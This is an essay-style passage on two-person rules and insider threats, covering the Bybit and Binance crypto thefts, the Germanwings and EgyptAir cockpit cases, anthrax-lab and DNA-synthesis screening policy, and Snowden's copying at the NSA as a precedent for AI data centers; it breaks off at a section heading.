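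Clearer displays help only if they are accurate. *What I Sign Is Not What I See*, a January 2026 paper on wallet signatures, tested an interface that explains transactions in ordinary terms and found that it improved both usability and security. But the signers at Bybit had a readable description that was false and an accurate one that was nearly unreadable. The attackers could have falsified a better explanation on Safe's page just as easily.

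Software could also reject malicious transactions that people are likely to miss. Bybit's routine transfers mostly sent ether to its own hot wallet, so a check that allowed only such transfers would have blocked the replacement of the wallet's code. Rivas and colleagues suggest both a simpler wallet that cannot run arbitrary instructions and an internal service that checks transactions against fixed policies. *Intent-Bound Authorization for Cryptocurrency Withdrawals Under Backend Compromise* (2026) proposes several independent signing systems, each working out the effects of the exact transaction before signing it. The paper compares this to European payment rules, under which a customer's approval code is valid only for a particular amount and payee. However, one flaw could defeat all the signing systems if they ran the same software.

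### After Bybit

Safe rebuilt its systems and replaced all its credentials. It also began rejecting any proposed transaction whose details do not match its signature, and Rivas and colleagues confirmed that this check works. The check would have stopped the code used against Bybit, which attached signatures for one transaction to the details of another. But someone who controls the page can still change what signers see, so they need another source to verify what they are signing.

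Zhou said that Bybit should have moved from Safe to a better system, according to heise online's *Biggest theft in history*. An executive at Ledger similarly said that Safe's product suited hobbyists better than exchanges, but Ledger sells a competing product for companies. Changing suppliers may reduce the chance of a break-in, but signers who all rely on the new supplier's page still share one source of information.

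Thefts have grown since then. North Korean hackers stole $7.4 billion in cryptocurrency in the first ten months of 2026, more than half of what they have taken since 2017, according to TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto*. About nine-tenths of the 2026 total came from two exchanges. Bitget, which had lent Bybit about $100 million in ether after the 2025 theft, lost about $352 million in September (Reddy 2026, *North Korean cybercriminals linked to $352M heist from crypto exchange Bitget*). Binance, the largest exchange, lost about $6.3 billion on 29 October.

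The Binance thieves did not have to deceive a group of signers. *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened* (Donnelly, 2026) explains that hot wallets pay out without human approval, and that Binance's own systems signed the transactions the attacker had written. Binance's *Security Incident Update* reported no evidence that anyone had stolen a private key. The company later described a campaign dating back to June that used fake job interviews and malicious downloads to get into several employees' devices (Greig, 2026, *Binance CEO says 'months-long campaign' led to $6.3 billion theft*). North Korea denies responsibility.

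Both exchanges lost money from hot wallets, so these thefts are not evidence of whether human approvals have improved. Hackers may have turned to hot wallets because cold wallets had become harder to rob, or because hot wallets were easier all along. To decide between these explanations, one would need to know how often hackers have tried to deceive cold-wallet signers since Bybit, and how often they have failed.

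The thefts show that rules for cold wallets don't stop thieves who hijack an exchange's withdrawal system. Exchanges could not realistically ask people to approve every withdrawal, since one Binance wallet alone has sent nearly 19 million transactions. They could require approval for unusually large withdrawals, as Ronin planned to do after its theft. But if the approvers saw only what the hijacked system showed them, they could be deceived as Bybit's signers were.

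## Aircraft cockpits after Germanwings

An airliner's controls follow a 1-of-2 rule, meaning either pilot can fly the aircraft alone. A pilot who wants to crash it therefore needs nobody's consent, unlike the Bybit thieves, who had to trick three people into consenting. A second person in the cockpit has to protect the passengers in some way other than by withholding consent. After a Germanwings co-pilot killed himself and 149 other people in March 2015, regulators changed their minds more than once about how much protection a second person provides.

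### Ten minutes behind a locked door

Germanwings flight 9525 left Barcelona for Düsseldorf on 24 March 2015 with 144 passengers and six crew. Half an hour after takeoff, the captain told the co-pilot that he was leaving the cockpit. Within 30 seconds of the door closing, the co-pilot had set the autopilot to descend from 38,000 feet to 100 feet, the lowest setting available, according to the final report by the French air accident investigators, BEA's *Accident on 24 March 2015 at Prads-Haute-Bléone* (2016).

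The descent lasted ten minutes. Civil air traffic controllers called the aircraft 11 times on three frequencies and got no answer. About four minutes after the captain left, someone outside the cockpit used the keypad to ask for entry. Calls on the interphone followed, then knocking, and finally violent blows on the door. The cockpit microphones picked up the co-pilot's breathing until seven seconds before the aircraft hit a mountainside in the French Alps, killing everyone on board.

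The co-pilot had apparently rehearsed that morning on the flight out to Barcelona. While the captain was away from the cockpit for about four and a half minutes, the co-pilot repeatedly set the target altitude to 100 feet and then changed it. Controllers had already told the crew to descend, so the aircraft's path looked normal. The aircraft was transmitting the selected altitude by radio, but French controllers' screens did not yet display it.

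Medical screening had already failed to keep the co-pilot from flying. He had interrupted his training in 2008 because of severe depression, and his later medical certificates would become invalid if it returned. In December 2014 he began to show symptoms again, and two weeks before the crash a doctor diagnosed a possible psychosis and recommended hospital treatment. None of his doctors told the authorities or the airline. European rules relied on him to report his own illness, and doing so could have ended his career. He had borrowed about €41,000 to pay for his training and had no insurance against a long-term loss of income. In his last three months he took six periods of sick leave and flew on 35 days, and none of the pilots who flew with him reported a concern.

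### A door that one person can hold

After the hijackings of 11 September 2001, regulators required cockpit doors that could withstand gunfire, grenade fragments and attempts to force them. A pilot had to be able to lock the door from his seat. The rules also provided for the possibility that a pilot might collapse. On the Germanwings aircraft, a crew member outside could enter an emergency code, which sounded a buzzer in the cockpit for 15 seconds and then unlocked the door for five seconds. But a pilot inside could cancel the request by moving a switch to "lock", which also disabled the keypad for five minutes. He could repeat this as often as he liked.

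The emergency code therefore works only if the pilot inside is incapacitated or willing to let someone in. This is a sensible defense against hijackers, who could otherwise force a cabin attendant to reveal the code, much as the Northern Bank gang forced the managers to open the vault. But locking the door protects the passengers only when the danger is outside. On the Germanwings flight, it gave an insider sole control of the aircraft and kept out the only other pilot on duty. The captain might have been able to break through an older, weaker door. BEA concluded that the rule-makers had not fully considered a threat from inside the cockpit.

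Before Germanwings, a similar crash had already killed 33 people in Namibia in November 2013. The captain of the LAM Mozambique Airlines flight was alone in the cockpit when the autopilot was set three times to descend to the ground. The voice recorder captured repeated knocking and calls from people trying to get in.

A strong door can also keep a dangerous pilot out. In 2012 the captain of a JetBlue flight from New York to Las Vegas began to talk incoherently about religion and then left the cockpit. The first officer called in an off-duty captain to help. The disturbed captain tried his code but could not get back in, and passengers restrained him until the aircraft landed in Texas.

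BEA considered locks that a pilot could open from outside with a fingerprint or a key he carried. A fingerprint lock might have saved the Germanwings flight, but it could also have let the JetBlue captain back in. BEA also considered moving the cockpit door so that the secure area included a lavatory. Pilots would then never need to leave that area, but passengers would lose a lavatory. The investigators recommended none of these changes because they considered an attack from the cabin a greater threat than a pilot's suicide.

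### The regulators' changes of mind

Three days after the crash, EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, recommended that airlines keep at least two authorized people in the cockpit throughout a flight or take an equivalent precaution. In practice, a flight attendant would enter whenever one of the two pilots left. Within days of the crash, Canada ordered its airlines to adopt the two-person rule, which airlines in the United States already followed.

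EASA then surveyed opinion on the rule. Its *Summary of survey results* (2016) reports responses from 3,784 people and organizations in 56 countries, 86 percent of them individual pilots. Respondents who saw new risks in the rule most often named harm to security, and also mentioned distraction and a heavier workload for the cabin crew. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots' unions, objected that regulators had acted without thoroughly assessing the threats. Its position paper, *Minimum Occupancy of the Flight Deck* (2016), called the crash "an extremely rare event".

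The pilots' case was that the rule created more risk than it removed. It puts a person who has had less vetting than a pilot within reach of the controls, and the exchange of places can keep the door open for longer. Let p be the chance that the pilot left in the cockpit intends to crash, and s the chance that an attendant would prevent it. Let a be the chance that the attendant intends to attack, and t the chance that such an attack would succeed. Leaving aside hijackers who might rush the open door, the rule reduces the risk of a deliberate crash only if

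p × s > a × t.

Nobody has good figures for any of these. But attendants had access to cockpits before the rule existed, and one spent more than three minutes in the Germanwings cockpit during the climb. An attendant who wanted to crash the aircraft would also have to overcome a pilot, while a lone pilot only has to turn a dial. These facts weaken the objection about vetting. The objection that s is small is stronger, because if an attendant could rarely stop a pilot, even a slight added risk might outweigh the benefit.

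To keep individual pilots from dominating the result, EASA also analyzed a smaller group of 268 respondents. It included all 87 airlines, 22 national authorities and 65 trade associations that had answered, along with samples of 50 pilots, 35 cabin crew and nine others. In this group, 165 said the recommendation was not an effective and appropriate response, and 81 said it was. Even if every trade association and every sampled pilot was among the 165, at least 50 other respondents also rejected it, so the opposition was not confined to pilots and their unions. The survey measured opinions of the rule, not whether it had caused or prevented harm.

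In July 2016 EASA asked each airline to assess the risks and decide for itself whether to keep the two-person rule. The Flight Safety Foundation reported that Australia's regulator later took the same approach.

Supporters of the rule had some evidence too. An EASA task force noted in 2015 that airlines in many countries had long followed it, and that neither EASA nor its American counterpart knew of any incident caused by a cabin attendant in the cockpit. BEA suggested that an attendant could open the door in an emergency, and that another person's presence might interrupt the narrowed thinking common in people about to kill themselves. The co-pilot's behavior gives some support to the second point, because he waited until he was alone both to rehearse and to act. But if he had never been alone, he might have chosen another method.

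In May 2026 EASA restored its original recommendation that airlines follow the two-person rule. EASA's *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (2026) draws on experience in countries where the rule is mandatory, including the United States, China and Japan, and at European airlines that kept it voluntarily. It concludes that any new safety risks do not outweigh the danger of a pilot being locked out. The rule is still not compulsory in the European Union. A national authority may accept an airline's decision not to follow it if the airline documents an equally safe alternative. The recommendation does not cover flights with fewer than two cabin crew.

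Pilot suicides are too rare for a comparison between airlines to reveal much, so the absence of reported incidents is better evidence that the rule does little harm than that it prevents suicides. The new recommendation is also based largely on the danger that a pilot left alone will fall ill. An attendant is more useful in that case, because an unconscious pilot does not resist when someone opens the door.

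### Pulling against each other

EgyptAir flight 990 crashed into the Atlantic on 31 October 1999 with 217 people on board. A locked door played no part in the crash. The Boeing 767 carried two crews for the flight from New York to Cairo. The relief first officer would normally have taken over after three or four hours, but about 20 minutes after takeoff he persuaded a colleague to give up the seat. A few minutes later the captain went to the toilet.

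The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *EgyptAir Flight 990* (2002) reconstructs what followed. Alone in the cockpit, the relief first officer switched off the autopilot, reduced the engines to idle and pushed the nose down, quietly repeating "I rely on God". The captain returned about 12 seconds after the dive began and asked several times what was happening, but got no answer.

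Nine seconds after the captain returned, the elevators, the surfaces on the tail that raise and lower the nose, began moving to end the dive. The NTSB attributed this to the captain pulling on his control column. The two pilots' columns normally move together, but if one pilot pushes while the other pulls hard enough, the columns separate and each controls the elevator on its own side. The flight data show the left elevator moving to raise the nose while the right one moved to lower it. The NTSB concluded that the relief first officer cut off the fuel to both engines at about the same time. The captain kept telling him to "pull with me" until the recorders lost power, 32 seconds after the captain returned. The aircraft climbed for a while and then fell into the sea.

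Simulator tests showed that a pilot could have recovered from the dive at any point in the recording if nobody had worked against him. The captain had the skill and reached the controls quickly, but the NTSB thought he probably assumed at first that the relief first officer was also trying to save the aircraft.

Egypt's civil aviation authority rejected this account in a response that the NTSB published with its report. It argued that investigators had settled on suicide within days, partly because of a mistranslation, and had found no motive. Egyptians commonly say "I rely on God" when starting an everyday task. The authority pointed to sheared or deformed rivets in the elevator controls of this aircraft and other 767s. It also argued that shock waves near the speed of sound might have moved the left and right elevators in opposite directions, and complained that Boeing had refused to test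 this in a wind tunnel. Learmount reported that the Egyptian investigators considered the failure of two actuators, which move the elevators, a plausible cause but could not confirm it.

The NTSB replied that none of the mechanical failures it examined matched the flight data, and that the pilots could have recovered the aircraft after any of the four it studied most closely. It named the relief first officer's control inputs as the probable cause and left his reason undetermined. The NTSB's explanation is stronger because someone pulled the throttles back before the nose dropped, faster and further than the automatic system could have moved them. A broken elevator would not move the throttles or shut off the fuel. The lack of a motive is a real gap, but it leaves more doubt about why the relief first officer acted than about whether he did.

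Two other crashes in BEA's list suggest the same limit without depending on the Egyptian case. In 1982, a Japan Airlines captain who had schizophrenia pushed the nose down on approach, when the aircraft was 164 feet above the ground. The co-pilot pulled back on the controls but could not overcome him, and 24 people died. In 1994, a Royal Air Maroc captain flew his aircraft into the ground with the co-pilot beside him, killing 44 people.

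### Veto, intervention and witness

A second person can have a veto, so the act cannot go ahead without his consent. He can have the physical ability to stop or reverse an act that has begun. He can also be a witness, who notices the act, raises the alarm or deters it by being there.

| Second person | Veto | Physical ability to intervene | Witness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile officer with a launch key | Yes | Not needed, since he can withhold his key | Yes |
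| Second pilot in the cockpit | No | Yes, but the first pilot can resist | Yes |
| Cabin attendant in the cockpit | No | Little, apart from opening the door | Yes, if the attendant recognizes the act |
| Captain outside a locked door | No | None | Only that something is wrong |

Giving each pilot a veto over the controls would be dangerous, because one pilot's heart attack could then cause a crash. Aviation doctors accept roughly a 1 percent risk a year that a pilot will become incapacitated, because they assume the other pilot can take over. BEA pointed out that this assumption fails when a pilot's illness leads him to crash on purpose. It suggested a target at least 100 times stricter for such disorders, though it doubted that doctors could meet it. Having a second pilot protects passengers if the first collapses, but it also adds another person who could crash the aircraft alone.

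A flight attendant is less able than a pilot to recognize sabotage, and may see nothing wrong when a pilot turns a dial. EASA's recommended training covers "obvious pilot incapacitation", not sabotage, and only qualified pilots may sit in a pilot's seat. The threat of punishment may deter a bank clerk from stealing in front of a colleague, but it does little to deter someone who intends to die.

A flight attendant in the cockpit can help most by letting in someone who can fly. The Germanwings door had a handle that opened it mechanically from inside. If an attendant had used the handle at the first request for entry, the captain would have had more than six minutes to regain control, compared with about half a minute on the EgyptAir flight. The captain might still have had to fight the co-pilot for the controls, and a pilot who expected an attendant to open the door could choose a faster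 way to crash.

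## Pathogen laboratories and DNA synthesis

A scientist working alone in a pathogen laboratory can do harm without anyone else's consent, and has far more time to do it than a pilot alone in a cockpit. The US government concluded that an Army researcher worked alone in his laboratory in the evenings to prepare the anthrax that killed five people in 2001, but he died before a court could test the evidence. The case led to a debate about whether such laboratories should require a second person, and federal advisers mostly opposed such a rule.

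### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, someone mailed at least five envelopes of anthrax spores to news organizations in New York and Florida and to two US senators. At least 22 people contracted anthrax. The FBI for a time suspected Steven Hatfill, a former Army researcher whom it later cleared, and then settled on Bruce Ivins, an anthrax specialist at the Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland. Prosecutors were preparing to seek an indictment when Ivins took an overdose, and he died on 29 July 2008. The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) names him as the sole perpetrator.

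Ivins kept a flask of highly purified spores in a cold room inside his containment suite. According to the suite's access records, he spent less than nine hours there on evenings and weekends from January to July 2001, but more than 31 in September. He was there alone for about seven hours over the three evenings before the first mailing, and for about 15 hours over eight consecutive evenings before the second. He told investigators he went there to get away from a difficult home life, and his notebooks gave no scientific reason for most of the hours.

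Ivins's solitary work was important to the government's case because the spores in the letters were a dry powder. According to the Department of Justice, drying anthrax breaks international treaties, so a colleague who noticed Ivins doing it would have been alarmed.

Investigators used genetics to link the letters to the flask. They collected 1,070 samples of the strain found in the letters. Only eight contained all four mutations they were looking for, and they traced all eight to Ivins's flask. In 2011 a National Research Council committee concluded that this evidence was consistent with the flask being the source but did not prove it. The same mutations might have arisen independently in another culture. The committee also found that nobody could reliably infer how much time or skill it took to make the powder, which weakens the argument based on Ivins's evening hours.

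In their response of 15 February 2011, listed among the Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Documents*, the FBI and the Justice Department maintained that the whole investigation, not the science alone, had identified Ivins. The case against him is circumstantial and will never go to trial. But the access records show a weakness in the laboratory's security whether or not he was guilty. A scientist could be alone night after night with anthrax and the equipment to dry it, and apparently nobody asked him why at the time.

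### Whether a second person was required in 2001

Pedersen writes that Ivins got around two-person control at Fort Detrick. He cites documents suggesting that such a rule existed while Ivins worked there, but leaves open how extensive it was.

The official record suggests that no two-person rule applied to Ivins's suite in the autumn of 2001. The Department of Justice calls his evening hours there suspicious because they were unusual and unexplained, but does not accuse him of breaking a rule by being alone. He had also worked some evenings and weekends in earlier years, generally on experiments recorded in his notebooks. The Army began its security program for pathogen laboratories only in 2001 and did not put it into effect until 2005. Until then, federal rules on dangerous pathogens had dealt largely with shipping.

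Pedersen's documents may still be accurate. Ivins worked at the institute until 2008, so a rule the Army introduced after the attacks could have applied to him for years.

If the rule had existed in 2001, a colleague would have had to spend about 22 hours with Ivins over those 11 evenings. To prepare the letters in the laboratory, he would have needed an accomplice or a partner who did not understand what he was doing. The second was a real possibility, because neither of his two laboratory technicians could describe the flask to investigators. One believed the spores in it had run out, and the other believed she was still adding to them. Both also worked for him, much as the clerks who settled Nick Leeson's trades at Barings worked for Leeson.

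### Cameras or colleagues

Many of the proposals that followed the FBI's accusation aimed to identify dangerous employees before they acted, according to the National Academies' *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009). A two-person rule has the advantage of not requiring anyone to predict who is dangerous. But it also has major drawbacks, and several groups of experts judged that cameras would work better.

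The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found in its 2009 report *Department of Defense Biological Safety and Security Program* that an insider could probably get a pathogen out of a military laboratory whatever the defenses. It objected to a two-person rule because the second person is expensive, gets little work done while observing, and must enter a dangerous room for no scientific reason. Covering every procedure might require having up to four people available for each one. The rule also treats every employee as a suspect, and two people who collude can defeat it.

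The board added that a wrongdoer can see when his partner's back is turned, but cannot tell when someone is watching through a camera. This is a good argument for video if someone does watch. The board found that the people watching usually weren't experts in laboratory work, and that most laboratories kept recordings for only 30 to 45 days. It judged neither method effective as laboratories then used it. It preferred an improved video system, with longer storage and random checks by supervisors.

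Video would have been nearly useless as evidence in the anthrax case if the laboratory had kept it only briefly. If recordings were erased after 45 days, those from mid-September 2001 would have been gone by early November unless someone had saved them. Investigators did not trace the spores to Ivins's flask until 2007.

The value of random checks depends on how many sessions the supervisors review. Suppose that they review one evening session in ten, chosen at random, and that every session contains something they would recognize as wrong. The chance that they catch a wrongdoer within n sessions is

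P = 1 − 0.9^n.

Ivins worked three evenings just before the first mailing. If a supervisor had reviewed recordings of a random 10 percent of evening sessions, the chance of catching him within three sessions would have been 27 percent. Over 11 sessions, it would have been 69 percent. A 90 percent chance within three sessions would have required reviewing more than half of all evening sessions. That might still cost less than a second person, because a supervisor can watch a recording at high speed and without protective clothing. But the supervisor might not watch it until the spores were already in the mail, whereas a colleague in the room could object at once.

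The directors of all the major American laboratories at Biosafety Level 4, the highest level of containment, also preferred video. LeDuc, Holbrook and colleagues (2009) report this consensus, reached at a 2008 meeting, in *Potential Impact of a 2-Person Security Rule on BioSafety Level 4 Laboratory Workers*. The directors were mainly concerned about safety, because a worker who knows a colleague is waiting may hurry, and hurry and distraction lead to mistakes with microbes that can kill him. They did want a second person for some tasks, such as handling monkeys, moving heavy objects and training new staff.

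LeDuc and colleagues based the claim about hurrying on general research into human error, not on a comparison of laboratories with and without the rule. The directors would also have had to find the staff to comply with it. They point out that more than two people usually work near each other during the day, so the rule would require extra staff mostly on evenings, weekends and holidays. Those are the hours when Ivins was alone and when the rule would have offered the most protection.

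His suite was also at Biosafety Level 3, one level below the directors' laboratories, and an observer is generally in less danger at Level 3. A rule limited to solitary after-hours work at that level would avoid some of the directors' objections, but not the cost.

The Defense Science Board had a different objection to two-person escorts for shipments of pathogens. Its members thought an ordinary-looking package among thousands was safe because nobody would notice it, and that an escort might make it less safe.

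### What the biosecurity board decided

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, twice considered whether to require a two-person rule. Its first report, *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009), rejected a compulsory national program for screening and monitoring staff with access to select agents, the pathogens and toxins that the government regulates most strictly. The report mentions a "general lack of support" for the two-person rule, but only in its summary of comments at a public meeting that April, where speakers complained of the cost and the difficulty for small laboratories. Pedersen writes that NSABB repeatedly rejected calls to mandate the rule, but the 2009 report is less definite than that.

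In its June 2011 *Draft Report on Personnel Reliability and Culture of Responsibility*, NSABB opposed a federal mandate for either a second person or video monitoring. The final version, *Guidance for Enhancing Personnel Reliability and Strengthening the Culture of Responsibility* (2011), called both measures "potentially useful" but did not recommend them for broad use, leaving each institution to decide based on its own risk assessment.

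The board reasoned in 2009 that the threat from insiders was probably small, and that heavy security might drive talented scientists into other fields or other countries. With fewer researchers developing vaccines and treatments, more people could die than an insider would kill. This argument is serious, but the board had no measurements of either effect. In 2011 it acknowledged that nobody can directly measure whether such precautions have reduced the threat from insiders.

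A laboratory pays the full cost of a second person, while the public bears most of the harm if a pathogen gets out. If the choice is left to institutions, a laboratory that weighs only its own costs and risks will therefore adopt a two-person rule less often than the public interest requires.

### The case for a second person

Richard Ebright, a chemical biologist at Rutgers University, argued for federal legislation. He said in The Scientist's *How to fix biosecurity?* that the mailings would in all likelihood not have happened if laboratories like Ivins's had had both video surveillance and a two-person rule in 2001. But he made nearly the same claim for video alone in The Scientist's *Biosecurity rules under review*, so his argument does not show how much the second person would have added.

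Better support for the two-person rule comes from one of its critics, the Defense Science Board. The Board thought that a second person would do little to prevent the theft of a small sample, but would be "very likely" to detect someone preparing a pathogen for use as a weapon. This difference is plausible because a theft can take seconds and look like ordinary work, while growing, purifying and drying spores takes hours and has few innocent explanations.

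How much this protects the public depends on whether an attacker needs the laboratory for the later steps. The board thought an attacker could do them elsewhere with makeshift equipment. In 2001, before investigators suspected Ivins, they asked him to examine the powder. He wrote that these were not "garage" spores and that their maker had probably used professional techniques. If he was right, a competent witness in the laboratory might have stopped the attack. But the National Research Council's doubts about inferring the maker's skill also apply to his opinion.

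The US government has since adopted parts of the idea. Federal regulations require the FBI to check everyone with access to select agents. For the most dangerous ones, including anthrax, rules dating from 2012 also require the laboratory to assess each person's suitability and to limit after-hours access to people a designated official has approved. The regulations do not require a second person in the room. The official knows who may work at night but need not know what they do there.

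Military laboratories go further in one respect, with a two-person rule for access to "resource stocks" of pathogens, which Cole lists in *Overview of DoD Biological Select Agent and Toxin Policies*. Supervising access to the stocks takes far less of a colleague's time than supervising all work with the pathogen, but it would not stop a scientist who withdrew a sample for an approved experiment and then grew more of it alone.

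### The vials from Winnipeg

On 21 January 2009, the researcher Konan Michael Yao left Canada's National Microbiology Laboratory in Winnipeg with 22 vials. US customs officers found them in the trunk of his car in early May. Until then, senior officials at the laboratory did not know anything was missing. Yao was moving to a job at the US National Institutes of Health, and he told the officers that he did not want to start his research over.

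Pedersen says that the vials contained the Ebola virus, but Canadian health officials said at the time that the vials held genetic material from Ebola research, which could not infect anyone. The theft was therefore much less dangerous than it sounds, and Yao does not seem to have intended any harm.

Yao's case does show why a two-person rule cannot replace an inventory. A colleague who saw him packing vials from his own project might well not have been suspicious, and the rule provides no count of what remains after both people leave. Regular counts could have revealed the loss within weeks if the laboratory's inventory had included harmless as well as dangerous material.

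Inventories work less well for pathogens than for gold or uranium, because a thief can take a trace of a living culture and grow more. The record for Ivins's flask contained an arithmetical error of 100 milliliters. Investigators who reconstructed the flask's history found 14 unrecorded withdrawals and about 220 milliliters that they could not account for. They believed that the attacker had grown the spores in the letters from material in the flask, and a much smaller amount could have been enough to start the culture.

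Ivins also both looked after the flask and kept its record, two duties that a bank would separate. If someone else had periodically measured the flask's contents and checked the result against the other laboratories' receipts, the errors would at least have come to light before 2001. The NSABB's 2011 draft listed inventories and transfers among the tasks for which a second person is useful.

### How a DNA supplier checks an order

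An attacker may not need to steal a pathogen. Almost all select agents occur in nature, and the Defense Science Board warned in 2009 that people could also make many pathogens from synthetic genetic material, using published sequences. The board thought this already required only a technician's skills, and may have understated the difficulty at the time. But in 2018 a Canadian team reported that it had reconstructed horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from pieces of DNA ordered from a commercial supplier.

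Most laboratories buy the DNA they need. A researcher enters a sequence of the letters A, C, G and T on a supplier's website, and the supplier makes the molecule and mails it. Most orders are for harmless purposes, such as studying a gene in yeast.

A supplier that screens its orders checks both the sequence and the customer before shipping. Software compares the sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a worrying match, a specialist examines the order, because harmless organisms share many genes with dangerous ones. The supplier also confirms who the customer is, where they work and, for a worrying sequence, why they need it. The supplier can then fill the order, ask for more information, refuse, or report the customer to the authorities.

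The supplier is therefore a second party that can refuse an order, and it has two advantages over a colleague in the laboratory. It does not share the customer's friends or superiors. It also examines the sequence it will make, whereas Bybit's signers saw a description that did not match the transaction they were approving.

A DNA supplier relies largely on what the customer and his institution say about his purpose, so screening is more effective against a stranger than against an insider. An anthrax researcher at a respected institute who orders anthrax DNA is a legitimate customer and looks like one. The supplier also has a commercial reason to approve orders, because screening takes time and money and annoyed customers may go elsewhere. Many of the largest suppliers have followed a common screening procedure since 2009 through the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group,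 but membership is voluntary.

### Machines that replace the supplier

A benchtop synthesizer makes DNA in the customer's own laboratory, so nobody outside that laboratory needs to see the sequence. A researcher loads the machine with chemicals, enters a sequence and collects the product, often within a day. These machines have mostly made short pieces of DNA, which limits their uses, but manufacturers are working to make longer ones.

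The manufacturer can restore some of the supplier's role by building in software that must check the sequence before the machine will start. The manufacturer can also vet buyers, but only once, at the time of sale, and the person who buys a machine for a department is often not the person who uses it five years later. A supplier, by contrast, checks each order when it arrives and can ask questions about it.

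Laboratory automation could remove potential witnesses. In a conventional laboratory, a scientist who wants something unusual may need help from a technician, who can ask what it is for. A robot carries out its instructions, so if the scientist owns the robots, fewer people might notice.

If a lone defector rents laboratory robots from a company that runs experiments for remote customers, the company becomes a second party that receives every instruction in writing and can check it before the robots begin. The effect of automation on security therefore depends on who controls the equipment and whether they examine the requests.

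### The law on screening

The United States first tried to encourage screening through its research funding. A White House framework published in 2024 was to require anyone spending federal money on life-science research to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, only from companies that screen, starting in the spring of 2025. That May, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and the deadline passed without a new version. Early in 2026, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill under which the Commerce Department would require suppliers to screen, whoever their customers were.

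In October 2024 the British government asked suppliers, in non-binding guidance, to screen orders and customers. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would legally require screening across the European Union and also cover benchtop machines. The proposal needed the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states.

The American framework places a condition on research grants, which binds buyers who receive public money but leaves private buyers free to use a supplier that does not screen. The European proposal places a duty on suppliers, which covers all their customers, but an attacker could still look for a supplier in another country. In either case, the average level of screening matters less than whether an attacker can find an exception, because even if nine suppliers out of ten screen, an attacker who can identify and use the tenth faces no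 screening.

### Requiring two people to order DNA

Few proposals would require two people at the customer's institution to authorize a DNA order or the use of a synthesizer. The policy debate has concentrated on the supplier. Some existing practices come close to a two-person rule. American guidance suggests that a supplier with doubts about an order can contact the biosafety officer at the customer's institution, who oversees the safe handling of microbes there. SecureDNA, a free screening system, lets biosafety officers issue a digital certificate confirming that a particular researcher may order specific hazardous sequences.

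A second authorizer of this kind could contribute knowledge of the customer's work that the supplier lacks. A biosafety officer can check whether the institution has approved the project and whether the project needs the sequence. This would help most against an insider at a respected laboratory, whom an outside company has little reason to doubt. The officer should not report to the scientist who places the order, and should receive the screening results and the actual sequence instead of the scientist's summary of it.

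The table compares who would have an opportunity to refuse a hazardous request under different arrangements.

| How the customer obtains the DNA | Without a second authorizer | With a second authorizer at the institution |
|---|---|---|
| Institutional order, supplier screens | Supplier | Supplier and authorizer |
| Institutional order, supplier does not screen | Nobody | Authorizer |
| Private order, supplier screens | Supplier | Supplier |
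| Private order, supplier does not screen | Nobody | Nobody |
| Institution's benchtop machine, no built-in screening | Nobody | Authorizer, if the machine enforces the rule |

The second authorizer makes the biggest difference in the second and last rows, where nobody else examines the request. He makes no difference in the fourth row, because a private order does not pass through the institution. Only screening by every supplier would close that gap, so a two-person rule for customers can supplement universal screening but not replace it.

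The rule would add little work if it applied only to hazardous sequences. Requiring two approvals for every order would slow much ordinary research, and an officer who approved hundreds of harmless orders a week would soon stop reading them. But software would first have to identify the hazardous sequences, so an institution that buys from a supplier without screening would have to screen its own orders.

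The manufacturer of a benchtop DNA synthesizer could require a biosafety officer to approve any sequence that the built-in screening flags. The approval should apply only to that exact sequence, so that the user cannot change the sequence after approval. As with the purchasing system that one administrator controls, the rule would protect little if the user could grant himself the officer's role or switch off the screening.

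## Data centers

System administrators can often get around the controls that stop other users, because their job includes maintaining those controls. Edward Snowden was an administrator for the US National Security Agency (NSA) in Hawaii when he began copying secret documents, some of which he gave to journalists in 2013. The NSA responded with a two-person rule for administrators and server rooms, and government auditors later examined how fully it had implemented part of the rule. The NSA case is the closest precedent for an AI data center, where administrators and technicians maintain the machines that hold model weights.

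### What Snowden could copy alone

The most detailed official account of the copying is the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures of Former National Security Agency Contractor* (2016). The committee's staff did not interview Snowden or his co-workers. In The Intercept's *Newly Declassified House Intel Report on Snowden Is Rifled With Obvious Falsehoods* (2016), Snowden rejected the claim that he was in contact with Russian intelligence. The review's description of his methods is probably more reliable than the rest of it, because that description comes largely from the NSA's reconstruction.

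Snowden's job included moving large numbers of files between servers, so the amount he copied from July 2012 on set off no alarms. He used two ordinary download programs that administrators already had on the network, with short scripts to fetch numbered web pages in sequence. He then used his administrator's privileges to search other employees' personal network drives. In the spring of 2013 he moved to a job in another building, where his desk lacked the type of workstation he had been exploiting, so he drove 20 minutes back to his old desk after hours to take documents out. He removed about 1.5 million documents, by the committee's count.

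A fellow administrator noticed that Snowden's drive held far more data than most people's and asked him what he was doing. Snowden gave an explanation that fitted his duties. The colleague had the technical knowledge that the Air Force requires of a partner in a no-lone zone, but apparently had no duty to check that explanation.

The committee concluded that requiring two people for every transfer to removable media would have greatly reduced the theft or prevented it. This is plausible, because Snowden could do most of his searching unnoticed but still had to get the files out of the building. Such a rule would cost much less than pairing administrators for all their work. But it would have failed if the second person had accepted Snowden's word about what the files were.

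Accounts conflict on whether colleagues gave Snowden their passwords. Reuters, citing one unnamed source, reported in November 2013 that he might have persuaded 20 to 25 co-workers to do so. Snowden called the report "simply wrong", according to ABC News' *Edward Snowden Denies 'Stealing' NSA Co-Workers' Passwords* (2014). The NSA then told Congress that Snowden had captured a password entered by one civilian employee, according to The Commercial Dispatch's *NSA leaker Snowden copied co-worker's password*. The employee did not know what Snowden intended. He lost his security clearance and resigned, and the NSA also restricted the access of a contractor and a member of the military, according to TIME's *NSA Memo Says Snowden Tricked Colleague to Get Password*.

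The House committee later wrote that Snowden had asked "several" co-workers for credentials. The evidence for a few co-workers is therefore much better than the evidence for 20 or more. But one borrowed password is enough to defeat a two-person rule that relies on passwords.

### The NSA's rule and the audit

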